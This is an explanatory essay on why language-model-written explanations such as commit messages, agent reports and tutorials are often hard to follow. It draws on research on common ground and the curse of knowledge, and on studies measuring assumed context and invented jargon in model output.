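# Why language models write explanations their readers cannot follow

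## What a writer has to know about a reader, and how a language model writes

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People now rely on these programs to write documentation, tutorials, reports and commit messages (the short notes programmers attach to code changes to describe them). Readers often complain that these texts make sense only to someone who has seen the material the model was working from. Even when the facts are right and the sentences are grammatical, a reader may not be able to tell what happened, because the explanation depends on a file they never opened or a name that nobody else uses.

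People also write explanations their readers cannot follow. Psychologists studied this failure long before language models existed, and their account of it starts with what a speaker and a listener share.

### Common ground and audience design

Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who may have met many men that day. He concludes that she means Jacques, because he knows Jacques is the only one she knows about. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, use this example to explain common ground, which is what two people both know and can each assume the other knows. Pierre remembers the other men, but Anne has never heard of them, so neither can rely on them as common ground.

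According to Clark and Murphy, common ground has three main sources. Members of a community can take for granted what everyone in it knows, as two Parisians can about Paris. People who have experienced something together can refer to it afterwards. People in the same conversation can build on what has come up in it.

Audience design is Clark and Murphy's term for fitting an utterance to the common ground with a particular listener. In a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark, people described postcards of New York to a partner. They used bare place names if they believed the partner was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions if not. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites this result in support of a general account of how speakers choose their words. In this account, a speaker keeps a mental model of the partner, including how much the partner knows, and weighs how well the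 partner will understand a given wording against the effort of saying it. The equivalent in writing is a reader model, the writer's working estimate of what the reader knows, has seen and needs.

Listeners expect speakers to take into account what their listeners know. In an experiment that Clark and Murphy describe, a researcher showed Stanford students a photograph of Ronald Reagan standing next to his budget director, the much less famous David Stockman. Students who were asked "You know who this man is, don't you?" answered that it was Reagan. When the question was "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took it to be about Reagan. Both questions said "this man", and the students worked out which man was meant from how much the speaker seemed to expect them to know. A reader who meets an unexplained phrase in a report will presumably reason the same way, conclude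 that the writer had grounds for thinking it was clear, and look for a meaning that the text never supplied.

New coinages depend most on common ground, because readers can't look them up in a dictionary. Most people who read that a photographer asked a man to "do a Napoleon for the camera" pictured a hand tucked inside a coat. Clark also tried "do a Nancy King to the salad", with a made-up name. People who had first read a suitable story about Nancy King understood the phrase as predicted, while those whose story didn't fit rejected the sentence and offered no interpretation.

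Two people can also build common ground from nothing. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) measured what happens to that common ground when the listener changes. One student, the director, had 12 abstract figures in a set order. A second student, behind a screen, had to put the same figures in that order, guided only by their conversation. Each pair did this six times. In an earlier study with the same task, one pair needed 54 words to settle on a figure that looked like someone "trying to climb stairs". They needed 11 words by the third round and four by the sixth, when "stair climber" had replaced the full description.

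Then a new partner took over. The director's average word count per figure changed as follows:

| What the new partner had experienced | Last round with the old partner | First round with the new partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently at the director's table and saw the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Was elsewhere, doing an unrelated task | 8.2 | 30.4 |
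| Sat in the room and heard everything, but never saw the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |

So speakers do go back to long descriptions for a newcomer. The last row is odd because the partner who had heard every label without seeing what it stood for needed more words than the partner who had heard nothing.

The director's foresight explains only part of this adjustment, though, because the new partner could ask questions, and some of the extra words will have been answers. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this back-and-forth grounding, in which the participants try to establish that the listener has understood what was said, making it part of their common ground. They add that grounding works differently in a letter than face to face. The reader of a report can't interrupt, so the writer has only the reader model to go on.

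### The curse of knowledge

When writers misjudge what a reader knows, they consistently overestimate it. This error comes from the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when addressing someone who knows less. *The Curse of Knowledge* (Heath and Heath, 2006) retells the best-known demonstration, a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, then a graduate student at Stanford. Newton asked some people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday", on a table, and asked others to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name the song correctly half the time, but the listeners named only three of 120 songs, or 2.5%.

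The low score shows only that tapping conveys a tune poorly. The more important result is that the tappers' forecast was 20 times too high. Heath and Heath think the tappers guessed too high because they couldn't help hearing the melody as they tapped, while listeners heard only knocks. Their short retelling doesn't compare the tappers with people who made the forecast without a tune in their heads, so some of the gap could be optimism.

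Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) made that comparison in the paper that introduced the term, *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They first had 51 business students estimate the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports that stopped at 1979. Other students then saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure filled in, and earned money for accurately guessing the first group's average estimate. The right strategy was to ignore the true figure, but their guesses leaned towards it. The guesses of students who hadn't seen the figure did not.

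Camerer and colleagues put the size of the error into one number, $w$:

$$\text{guess} = w \times (\text{what the informed person knows}) + (1-w) \times (\text{what the others think})$$

At $w = 0$ the informed person sets the extra knowledge aside completely, and at $w = 1$ they treat everyone else as knowing it too. In an invented example, suppose the first group expected earnings of 4.00 and the truth was 3.00. An informed student with $w = 0.4$ would guess that the first group had said 3.60. In the experiments $w$ generally fell between 0 and 1. Telling people the correct answer after each guess made no clear difference to $w$, but having them trade assets whose value depended on the first group's estimates cut $w$ by about half.

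The example of Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, suggests how the error might arise. Its earnings per share rose from $3.37 in 1979 to $3.66 in 1980, and the report included a passing remark that an acquisition had lowered the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. To somebody who knows the answer, that remark looks like a clue any reader would notice, even though it doesn't stand out from the other remarks to somebody who doesn't know.

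The same thing happens in prose. In *Why Academics Stink at Writing* (2014), the psychologist Steven Pinker asks why honest scholars with clear ideas write sentences that even their colleagues can't understand. His main psychological explanation is the curse of knowledge, which means it doesn't occur to writers that readers haven't learned the jargon or can't supply a step that seemed too obvious to mention. In one paper he read, participants saw an "assessment word" after each sentence. Pinker had to work out that this word was either "true" or "false", because the researcher had named it for its role in the experiment, which readers couldn't know.

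Pinker traces such labels to two effects of expertise. Through chunking, the mind packs a set of ideas into a single unit with a name, and the name then feels like an ordinary word. Through functional fixity, people come to think of a thing by the use they make of it. That is how a tap on the elbow, in an article about an illusion of touch, became a "poststimulus event". The article also mentioned "the rabbit illusion" as if everyone knew it, and Pinker, after nearly 40 years in the field, did not. (Taps on the wrist, elbow and shoulder feel like a small animal hopping up the arm.)

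Pinker describes another habit, in which writers say too much about their own profession. Researchers often open papers on how children learn to talk by saying that more and more psychologists are studying the subject, though most readers want to read about the children. They spend their days among other researchers, so they write about their profession whether or not it is useful to the reader.

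The essay argues from examples and experience, and it doesn't measure how much bad prose the curse accounts for. Pinker also blames academic life, which hardly rewards clear writing. A language model may produce similar sentences for different reasons. To see what those reasons could be, we need to know what information a model has when it writes.

### How an agent comes to write a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in text and produces a likely next token, the surrounding software adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. The context window is the text the model can draw on when it produces the next token. Anything else it can draw on comes from training and normally stays fixed while the model is in use.

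In a simple chat, the context window holds little more than the messages so far and some instructions from the company running the service. An agent's context window holds far more. An agent is a language model that works through many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). The model writes a command, then ordinary software runs it and pastes the output, called the tool result, into the context window. The model uses that result to write its next command, and the cycle sometimes continues for hours.

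Most current models also generate reasoning, a kind of working notes, before they act or answer. These notes influence what the model writes next, but products often hide them or show the user only a summary. A session is everything that happens in one run of an agent: messages, tool results, drafts and reasoning.

Long sessions can outgrow the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Often the same model writes the summary and then reads it to continue the work.

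At the end of the session, the agent writes a closing message, a commit message or a page of documentation for someone who has usually seen almost none of its work. The user typed the request and may have glanced at a few lines of output. A colleague who reads the commit message six months later hasn't seen even the request. Such readers are like the partner in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment who spent the first six rounds in another room, except that they often can't ask what a label like "stair climber" means.

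Training shapes the writing as well. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training comes after that, and is meant to shape how the model behaves. Two of its methods matter most here:

- **RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people prefer. Typically people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and the predictions then serve as the reward.
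- **RLVR**, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests.

For work that no program can check, developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

### One line from a sales report

In a made-up example, a shop owner thinks the total in the monthly sales report, 990, is too high and asks an agent to fix it. The agent first suspects that sales made close to midnight might be landing in the wrong month because of time zones. It spends an hour checking and finds that this is wrong.

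It then finds the real cause. Whenever a customer returns something, the shop's software saves a second copy of the original order. The report adds both copies and subtracts the refund once, so refunded orders worth 50, which should cancel out, push the total up by 50. In its reasoning the agent labels the extra copies "ghost rows". The program behind the report goes through the data twice, once to load the orders and once to add them up, and the agent puts a filter into the second of these passes to skip the copies. The total drops to 940. Three hours after the request, the agent writes to the owner:

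> Ghost-row gate now applied in the second pass; total is 940, not 990; timezone drift ruled out.

All of this is true, and an engineer who had followed the session would like how short it is. But only the middle part is useful to the owner. The rest fails in three ways.

"The second pass" is **assumed shared context**, because the text depends on something the reader has not seen and cannot work out. The owner does not know that the program goes through the data twice.

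"Ghost-row gate" is **invented jargon**, a label the model coined or shortened from a longer phrase and then used without defining it. The owner has the same problem as someone asked to "do a Nancy King to the salad" without being told what that means.

"Timezone drift ruled out" is an example of **epistemic leakage**, which occurs when something only the model knows shapes the text, though the reader has no access to it or no use for it. The owner never suspected time zones, and the investigation that ruled them out took place entirely inside the session.

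Assumed context and leakage both come from the gap between what the model has seen and what the reader has, but they need opposite repairs. The writer has to add the missing context and remove the leaked material. If the agent explained what the second pass was, the owner could follow that part of the message. If it explained the time zones just as fully, the owner would understand every word, but would be reading about a problem that never existed and might start worrying about time zones. A message that avoids all three faults is hardly longer than the original: "The report was counting refunded orders twice. I've fixed that, and the total is now 940 instead of 990."

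## Assuming the reader has seen what the model has seen

A text assumes shared context if a competent reader, with only the text and ordinary background knowledge, couldn't work out what the writer means. This test catches phrases like "the second pass", which meant nothing to the shop owner in the sales-report example.

Who counts as competent depends on the audience. A commit message is attached to a code change and read by programmers, who could probably find out from the code what "the second pass" was. The owner couldn't do that, so the same phrase can pass the test in a commit message and fail it in an email.

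### What goes missing

The easiest omission to spot is a reference to something the reader can't identify. Suppose the agent tells the owner, "I've updated the report to match." The agent may mean a file of notes that it wrote during the session and started calling "the report", but the owner has never seen that file. As with the photograph of Reagan and Stockman, the owner will take the wording as a sign that they ought to know which report the agent means. They will probably guess, wrongly, that it's the monthly sales report.

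A text can also leave out the purpose of a change. "Skip rows with duplicate order IDs" describes what the new filter does, but a colleague who reads it next year won't learn that refunds create the duplicates, and might delete the filter because it seems useless.

In tutorials, the missing information is often a step or a prerequisite. An agent might install a software library early in a session and leave that step out of the instructions it writes three hours later. The instructions then work on the agent's machine but fail for a reader who doesn't have the library.

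Some texts give a conclusion without the finding behind it. "You can ignore the March figures" may be sound advice, but a reader who hasn't seen the finding can't judge it. In *Knowledge isn't communication*, an opinion piece on Story Needle, Michael Andrews argues that conclusions without reasons sound authoritarian and that many readers find them less credible.

Readers notice some of these gaps sooner than others. A mysterious "report" is puzzling at once if the reader knows of no report, whereas a tutorial with a missing step reads smoothly until somebody tries it. A missing purpose may never come to light. So asking people whether a text was clear will find only some of the gaps. (A text written as a correction of a draft the reader never saw can look similar, but that is epistemic leakage.)

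### Short texts and wrong texts

A writer can leave out what the reader already knows. Two students who shared the phrase "stair climber" were right to use it instead of the 54-word description it had replaced.

Programmers may also explain less when they assume their readers share their context. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. A pull request is a proposed code change, usually with a written description, that other developers review before it is added to the project. Contributors who had already submitted many pull requests were less likely to write any description. The paper suggests that shared understanding and trust may make a description seem less necessary. But contributors with heavy daily workloads also explained less, so a short description can result from either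 shared understanding or hurry.

Missing context is also different from error. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) deals with descriptions that don't match the code they accompany. If the agent had told the owner that the total was now 930, the message would have been clear but false, and someone checking it against the code would have caught the mistake. The same person would approve "Ghost-row gate now applied in the second pass" because it is true, even though it is unclear.

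### How agents describe their code changes

Pull requests make it easy to compare agents with people, because both write them and public projects keep them. Each request contains one or more commits, each with its own message, and a description of the whole change. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) collected 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 from people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025. They scored the writing in random samples of 647 agent requests and 571 human ones.

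Their main tool was an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two texts with lists $a$ and $b$, the score is the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other.

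Pham and Ghaleb scored each commit message by measuring how close it was to one that a model called CodeT5 wrote from the code change alone. They scored each pull request description by comparing it with the commit messages in the same pull request. They also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, grade the commit messages out of 10.

| Median score | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message compared with CodeT5's version | 0.72 | 0.68 |
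| Commit message graded by GPT-4o | 4 out of 10 | 2 out of 10 |
| Description of the whole change compared with its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe single commits precisely but struggle to combine several into one coherent summary. The evidence that they struggle with summaries is thin. The gap for summaries is only 0.02, and its effect size is about a third of that for commit messages (0.04 against 0.12). At least half of the agents' requests also had nothing to combine, because they contained just one commit.

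A bigger problem is that neither similarity score measures whether a reader understood anything. If the agent from the shop example had opened a pull request and used the phrase "ghost-row gate" in both the commit messages and the description, the two would match closely, but a reviewer would be as lost as the owner was. A description that explained how refunds create duplicate orders would have less in common with the commit messages and would probably score lower.

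The commit score has a similar bias. CodeT5 gets only the code change, which usually doesn't show the reason for it, so a message that gives the reason differs more from CodeT5's version. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related objection, that two developers can write quite different messages for the same change and both be right.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) got the opposite result by comparing descriptions directly with the code changes. Agents scored slightly higher than people, 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure of similarity in meaning and 0.83 against 0.78 on another.

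It would be more informative to ask questions that a reader should be able to answer. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) introduces a similar method, CTXGAP, which poses the same questions about the state of a task twice, once with only the agent's report to answer from and once with the record of what the agent did. If a question can be answered from the record but not from the report, the report has left something out. This is close to the competent-reader test, but the record also contains many facts that no reader needs, so the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

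### The missing reason

To find out what a description should contain, Pirouzkhah and colleagues went through 22 guides for programmers and found eight recommended elements:

- the purpose of the change
- the reason it is necessary
- an explanation of the code
- links to related issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests)
- the kind of feedback the author wants
- the order in which to read the files
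- an explanation of the tests
- screenshots

A survey of developers then received 57 valid responses. The elements that mattered in the most pull requests were the purpose, the reason and the links to issues, all three of which connect the change to something outside the code.

People often leave out this context too. Only 55% of 80,000 pull requests stated a purpose, and 45% linked to an issue. The data end in 2019, before coding agents existed, so they roughly show how much context programmers omitted on their own.

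Pirouzkhah and colleagues give no such figure for the reason. They used a language model, Llama 3.1, to detect the elements, but only 30% of the descriptions it labeled as containing a reason did, so they dropped the reason from the rest of the analysis. The study found mostly negligible links between the elements the model could detect and how the review went, but it can't show whether giving a reason helps.

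*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo et al., 2026) measured how often agents' commit messages explain both what changed and why. A classifier trained to detect this found both in 70.4% of 2,823 messages from 675 security-related pull requests. The rate ranged from 31.3% for OpenAI Codex to 79.5% for Devin. Earlier research cited in the paper, most likely on commits written by people, found that about 44% of messages lacked one or the other. Agents may therefore be doing better than people, though the messages come from different projects.

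The classifier is fairly reliable, and agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 339 messages. But a message can contain a reason that the reader can't follow. "Added to stop ghost rows" has a what and a why, but doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what ghost rows are. The classifier's input also has placeholders instead of links, code snippets and function names, so an unfamiliar function name doesn't affect the score.

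A tool that sees only a code change may leave out the reason for it because the reason is often recorded elsewhere. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) has to piece reasons together from several kinds of project records. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) uses the issue linked to a commit to guide the commit message. An LLM judge gave the resulting messages an average score of 3.90, against 2.89 and 2.25 for two earlier methods. The judge was also given the issue, unlike someone reading the message alone.

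When an agent's commit message omits the reason for a change, the omission is harder to excuse, because the reason was often in the context window. The user often explains the problem at the start of the session, and the agent may have spent hours finding the cause.

### Tutorials and documentation

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 count missing steps or prerequisites in model-written text. The largest ones use everyday how-to instructions, not documentation that an agent wrote after a long session.

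*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) had models write instructions for 7,000 goals taken from web pages. An LLM judge compared each result with the original and looked for critical failures, meaning omissions or other faults serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. GPT-5 avoided critical failures in 68.0% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.1%.

One goal was to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. In the original instructions, the seller notifies the other owners and then waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy the share. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version skips the wait and goes straight from the notification to drawing up and signing the sale agreement, with nothing in the text to alert a reader to the missing step.

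These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to use exactly as many steps as the original, each in one concise sentence, which left little room for prerequisites. The judge also counted wrong quantities, contradictions and refusals as failures.

A newer benchmark, *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found fewer failures. It gave models only the goal of a wikiHow task and had them write full instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided critical failures in 92.1% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in about 84%. Scores were 16 points lower on average for 214 procedures from articles created in 2026, which most of the models can't have seen in training. In one failure, Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, wrote a recipe for turning ordinary flour into cake flour that has the reader sift the flour repeatedly but leaves out the cornstarch.

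It's doubtful that this last example is assumed shared context, because the model may have lacked the information about the cornstarch. Another part of StepBench suggests that such gaps are common. Rahmani and colleagues removed one step from a procedure, marked where it had been and offered four candidates to fill it. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 73.6% of the time, so even a strong model often fails to identify a missing step when it is among the options, though some of the wrong options were close. An omission counts as assumed shared context only if the model had the information and left it out, and neither benchmark distinguishes this from a model lacking the information.

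The most direct comparison with human tutorials favours the model. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had both a tutorial from the web and one written by Gemini 3.8 Flash for some tasks in common desktop programs. One of the researchers reviewed 20 such pairs, judged 18 of the model's tutorials and 15 of the human ones correct, and preferred the model's in 17 cases. Two of the model's tutorials and four of the human ones missed a required step.

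Twenty pairs and one reviewer is a small sample. The model also had an unusual advantage. Its input included the exact task and a screenshot of the starting screen, so it could name the actual file on the desktop, while the human authors were writing for anyone who might come across the page. An agent reporting on its session is in nearly the opposite position, because it has seen a great deal that the reader hasn't.

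Even so, some tutorials left out steps. One explains how to raise the maximum volume in the video player VLC but not that the player has to restart before the change works. Another, from outside the sample, explains how to travel to Neptune in the astronomy program Celestia by clicking on it in a list and pressing G. It doesn't tell the reader to click on the main view before pressing G. Without that click, the keystroke goes to the list and selects Gonggong, a different object.

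Annotators had already completed the tasks by following the human tutorials in Nguyen and colleagues' study, but the reviewer still found that four of the tutorials lacked a required step. The annotators were experienced computer users, and they presumably supplied the missing steps themselves without noticing. Anyone who tests a tutorial on skilled colleagues risks overlooking gaps in the same way.

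Researchers have tended to check whether software documentation contains enough information. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, built a tool to produce documentation equivalent to the code, and it succeeded for 53.4% of the functions they tried. Developers found its output more useful than the original human-written documentation. *Remember Your Trace* (2026) uses a similar criterion, whether someone could reproduce working code from the documentation. This is a demanding check on what the code does, but documentation can pass it without explaining what the code is for.

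Results for whole software projects are mixed. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) tests whether language models can answer questions about a project using its generated documentation, and concludes that current methods are of limited practical value. In *CIAO* (2026), developers mostly found model-written overviews of software clear and useful. But they seem to have judged overviews of their own projects, so they would already have had context that a newcomer lacks.

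### When the model can't tell how much the user saw

A model can safely assume that the reader of a commit message or a manual saw none of the session. Judging what the user saw is harder when writing a reply, because the context window may look the same whether the user followed every command or started the task and left.

Users differ a lot. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved. In the most common type, the user kept a steady goal and corrected the agent's output in detail. In another, the user made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent. A phrase like "the second pass" might be clear to the first kind of user and meaningless to the second.

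The conversation contains some clues about what the user knows. If the user has just objected to how the second pass handles refunds, they know what "the second pass" means. It's harder to tell when the user hasn't mentioned it, and tracking what they look at wouldn't be enough. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that the time a developer spends viewing code doesn't show whether they understood it.

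A writer who can't tell what the reader knows can still compare the costs of the two mistakes. Let $p$ be the chance that the reader lacks a piece of context, $L$ the time they would lose without it, and $c$ the time it takes to read a sentence supplying it. The sentence is worth including when

$$pL > c$$

Suppose a sentence of context takes five seconds to read, and a reader who needs it would lose five minutes without it. Including it saves time on average if there is more than a one-in-60 chance that the reader needs it. This is a reason to spell out what the message depends on, but not to retell the session, because most of what happened there would save the reader no time, and 40 extra sentences would take more than three minutes to read.

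Sometimes the model can tell what the reader hasn't seen. If the agent coined "ghost rows" in hidden reasoning and never used the phrase in a visible message, even a user who watched the whole session probably wouldn't know what it meant.

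## Making up terms and not defining them

In June 2026 Tamay Besiroglu was writing software with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and got reports with sentences like "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang." Besiroglu called them gibberish. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), quotes the complaint but thinks the sentence is about as hard to follow as the speech of someone from Britain or Australia.

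Most readers could work out that a scan used to freeze and that a change made that morning fixed it. But a "slim scan" could be a faster scan, a scan of fewer files or the name of a program, and a reader who doesn't know which can't check the fix or undo it.

### Four kinds of jargon

Readers use the word "jargon" for at least four problems, which need different repairs.

Nobody outside the session uses the coined label "slim-scan" in that sense. A label can be unclear even if every word in it is familiar. "3-submission backtest budget" might mean that a trading strategy can be tested on past prices only three times, or that somebody has set aside money for three tests. The writer has to define such a label or replace it with a plain description.

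Besiroglu's other example was "a latent-drift API-shape wrinkle". (An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another.) The phrase is hard to follow because it stacks nouns with nothing to connect them. The hyphens show which words belong together, but the drift could be the cause of the wrinkle or the wrinkle itself. Without hyphens, the grouping is also unclear, because three nouns can be grouped in two ways and four nouns in five. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) gives the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" as an example. A writer can fix a stack of nouns by putting back the small words that show how they are related.

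Other terms are real but come from a field the reader doesn't know. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, interviewed in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, gives "load-bearing" and "gated on" as examples. A load-bearing assumption is one that a conclusion depends on, as part of a building depends on a load-bearing wall. A release that is "gated on" a test can't go ahead until the test passes. Many of the words in coding agents' output were unfamiliar to Deng, who then found that they already existed in various technical areas. Deng thinks Claude can draw on the precise terms of many communities as no single person could.

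A text that mixes the words of builders, statisticians and network engineers is fully clear only to someone who belongs to all three groups. Readers can look these words up, though, which they can't do with "slim-scan".

Even a familiar term can lose its meaning through overuse. Calling a wall load-bearing is useful because some walls aren't. In *Claudialect*, Jadhav (2026) objects that the model also calls functions and paragraphs load-bearing, and that a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything.

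An agent can also confuse readers with familiar words if it uses several names for one thing. Suppose the agent in the shop example writes the owner a longer message that calls the same fault "duplicate orders" in the first paragraph, "refund copies" in the second and "phantom entries" in the third. Readers tend to assume that a new name means a new thing, so the owner may think the sales report had three faults. Many people learn at school to vary their words, which works in a story but confuses readers of a bug report. Defining all three names would only make the message longer, so the agent should pick one and use it throughout.

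One phrase can have several of these faults. "Ghost-row gate" is a coined label and a stack of three nouns, and it uses "gate" in an engineer's sense that the shop owner may not know.

### When a new term is worth having

A new term is legitimate if the writer defines it and uses it again, and if the term saves the reader effort. "Stair climber" met all three conditions for the two students who used it, because they had agreed on its meaning and needed it in every round.

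Suppose the agent has to write a long account of how the shop's software handles refunds. It could replace the ten-word phrase "the second copies that the software saves of refunded orders" with "ghost rows". The definition "I'll call these ghost rows" adds five words, and each later use saves eight. If the account mentions the copies 20 more times, the label saves about 150 words, but it saves nothing in a message that mentions them only once.

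Even in the long account, "duplicate orders" would be better than "ghost rows". It is just as short, and the owner already understands it. A coined label therefore has to be better than the best plain phrase, not just shorter than a full description.

The definition also has to be somewhere the reader will see it. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* points out that people read a dense paragraph in a chat once and forget it, but a saved plan or specification has more readers, including colleagues who missed the conversation and the model in later sessions, which treats the file as fact. If the agent defined "ghost rows" only in the chat, these readers won't have the definition. Even within one session, compaction can separate a label from its definition.

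According to mcp.directory, some programmers say the complaints go too far because words such as "footgun" (a feature that makes it easy to harm yourself) and "idempotent" (having the same effect whether done once or several times) were standard shorthand long before language models. They're right about messages to other programmers. A colleague would understand from "The script is idempotent" that running it twice is safe, but the shop owner would need the longer version.

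Deng sees a practical benefit in learning agents' vocabulary, since someone who knows it can follow an agent's output without asking for simpler language. This helps with "load-bearing", which means much the same thing from one task to the next, but not with "slim-scan", which may never come up again.

### "Claudish" and other companies' models

People have nicknamed this style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. The blog slhck.info (2026) tentatively credits the word to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI. The nickname covers more than unexplained terms. The blog uses it for stock phrases such as "honest caveat" and for compressed half-sentences that use nouns as adjectives. The sentence "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link" prompted the blogger to change the model's instructions. In the newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick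 writes that he noticed Claude's odd style in Fable's progress reports and even in the software it built, and he mentions the expressions "carrying the weight" and "earning the answer".

Users complain about other models too, although the name suggests that only Claude writes like this. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied to Besiroglu that GPT-5.5 also invents "weird technical jargon". The AI Downside's *'It Answers in Poetry Now'* (2026) collected a week of Reddit posts in which users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT described answers buried under paragraphs of jargon. The site exists to document what is wrong with AI, so it probably did not look for satisfied users. In Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026), a developer who can still read code reports being unable to understand pull request titles and descriptions, and blames automatically generated text in general.

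In a dissenting post, *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) finds that GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 4 write more normally than Claude. cmart says Kimi K3 sounds like Claude because its developers partly trained it on Claude's output. But cmart's main complaint is about short, punchy sentences, and a model could avoid those and still leave its terms undefined.

Counts by individual users are limited evidence. One user's figures for a single word, "load-bearing", show 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav, who reports these figures, warns that one person's count is thin evidence for a 24-fold increase, but is convinced there was a real jump because of the number of complaints.

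### Measuring the wording

Thomas Hikaru Clark (not the Clark who studied common ground) and colleagues made a more systematic comparison. Their first experiment covered 14 models. Nine were among the most capable at the time or close to it: four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The other five were small open models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI.

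The models wrote in three settings:

- **Chat.** Twelve models each held ten conversations, on topics such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. Nearly all the conversations ran to 12 replies.
- **Coding.** The nine larger models each looked for bugs in five public software projects, fixed what they could and discussed the changes with the project's owner.
- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, with one prompt per essay and no further conversation.

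Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human in the chat and coding sessions. In the coding sessions, it acted as a developer who knew what the project was for but wasn't an expert on the code. It saw the agent's messages but not the commands or their results, so it was in roughly the same position as the shop owner. The analysis covered only the final message of each turn.

Clark and colleagues looked for features that earlier research links to difficulty in reading. These are some of the examples they found in the models' writing:

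| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Relative clause with its own subject and no "that" | "the papercut people feel day-to-day" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "chaos expects you to remember it" |
| Related words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
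| Pair of neighbouring words that never occurs in a reference collection | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" |
| Words that are hard to predict from the two before them | "not really a gear trap" |

Most of these features can also save words. For example, "calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar". The sentence about tests appeared four times in one conversation. Programmers call a failing test "red", so the sentence means that each test failed on the original code, which shows that the test can detect the bug.

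The last feature in the table is measured by perplexity. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_{i-2},w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of word $w_i$ after the two words before it, based on a reference collection of text. A perplexity of 100 means that the next word was on average as hard to guess as one drawn from 100 equally likely words.

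Related words can be farther apart in longer sentences, so Clark and colleagues grouped sentences by length and weighted each writer's groups to match Wikipedia's mix of sentence lengths.

### Two comparisons

The first comparison was with human writing. The chats were compared with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Wikipedia provided a further comparison.

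These texts match the models' writing only roughly. A subtitle and a chat about renting a flat differ in subject as well as style, and an unusual subject brings unusual words. The second comparison controls for subject. Translation software turned each of the models' sentences into Japanese and then back into English, which roughly preserves the content but changes the wording. "Calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model could have expressed the same content without it.

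Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording no matter who wrote it, so some of the drop would occur with human writing too. The differences between models are more informative, since all the models' sentences went through the same software. Round-trip translation had the least effect on sentences from the Llama models and two of the three Olmo models, so the software can't fully explain the larger changes in the others.

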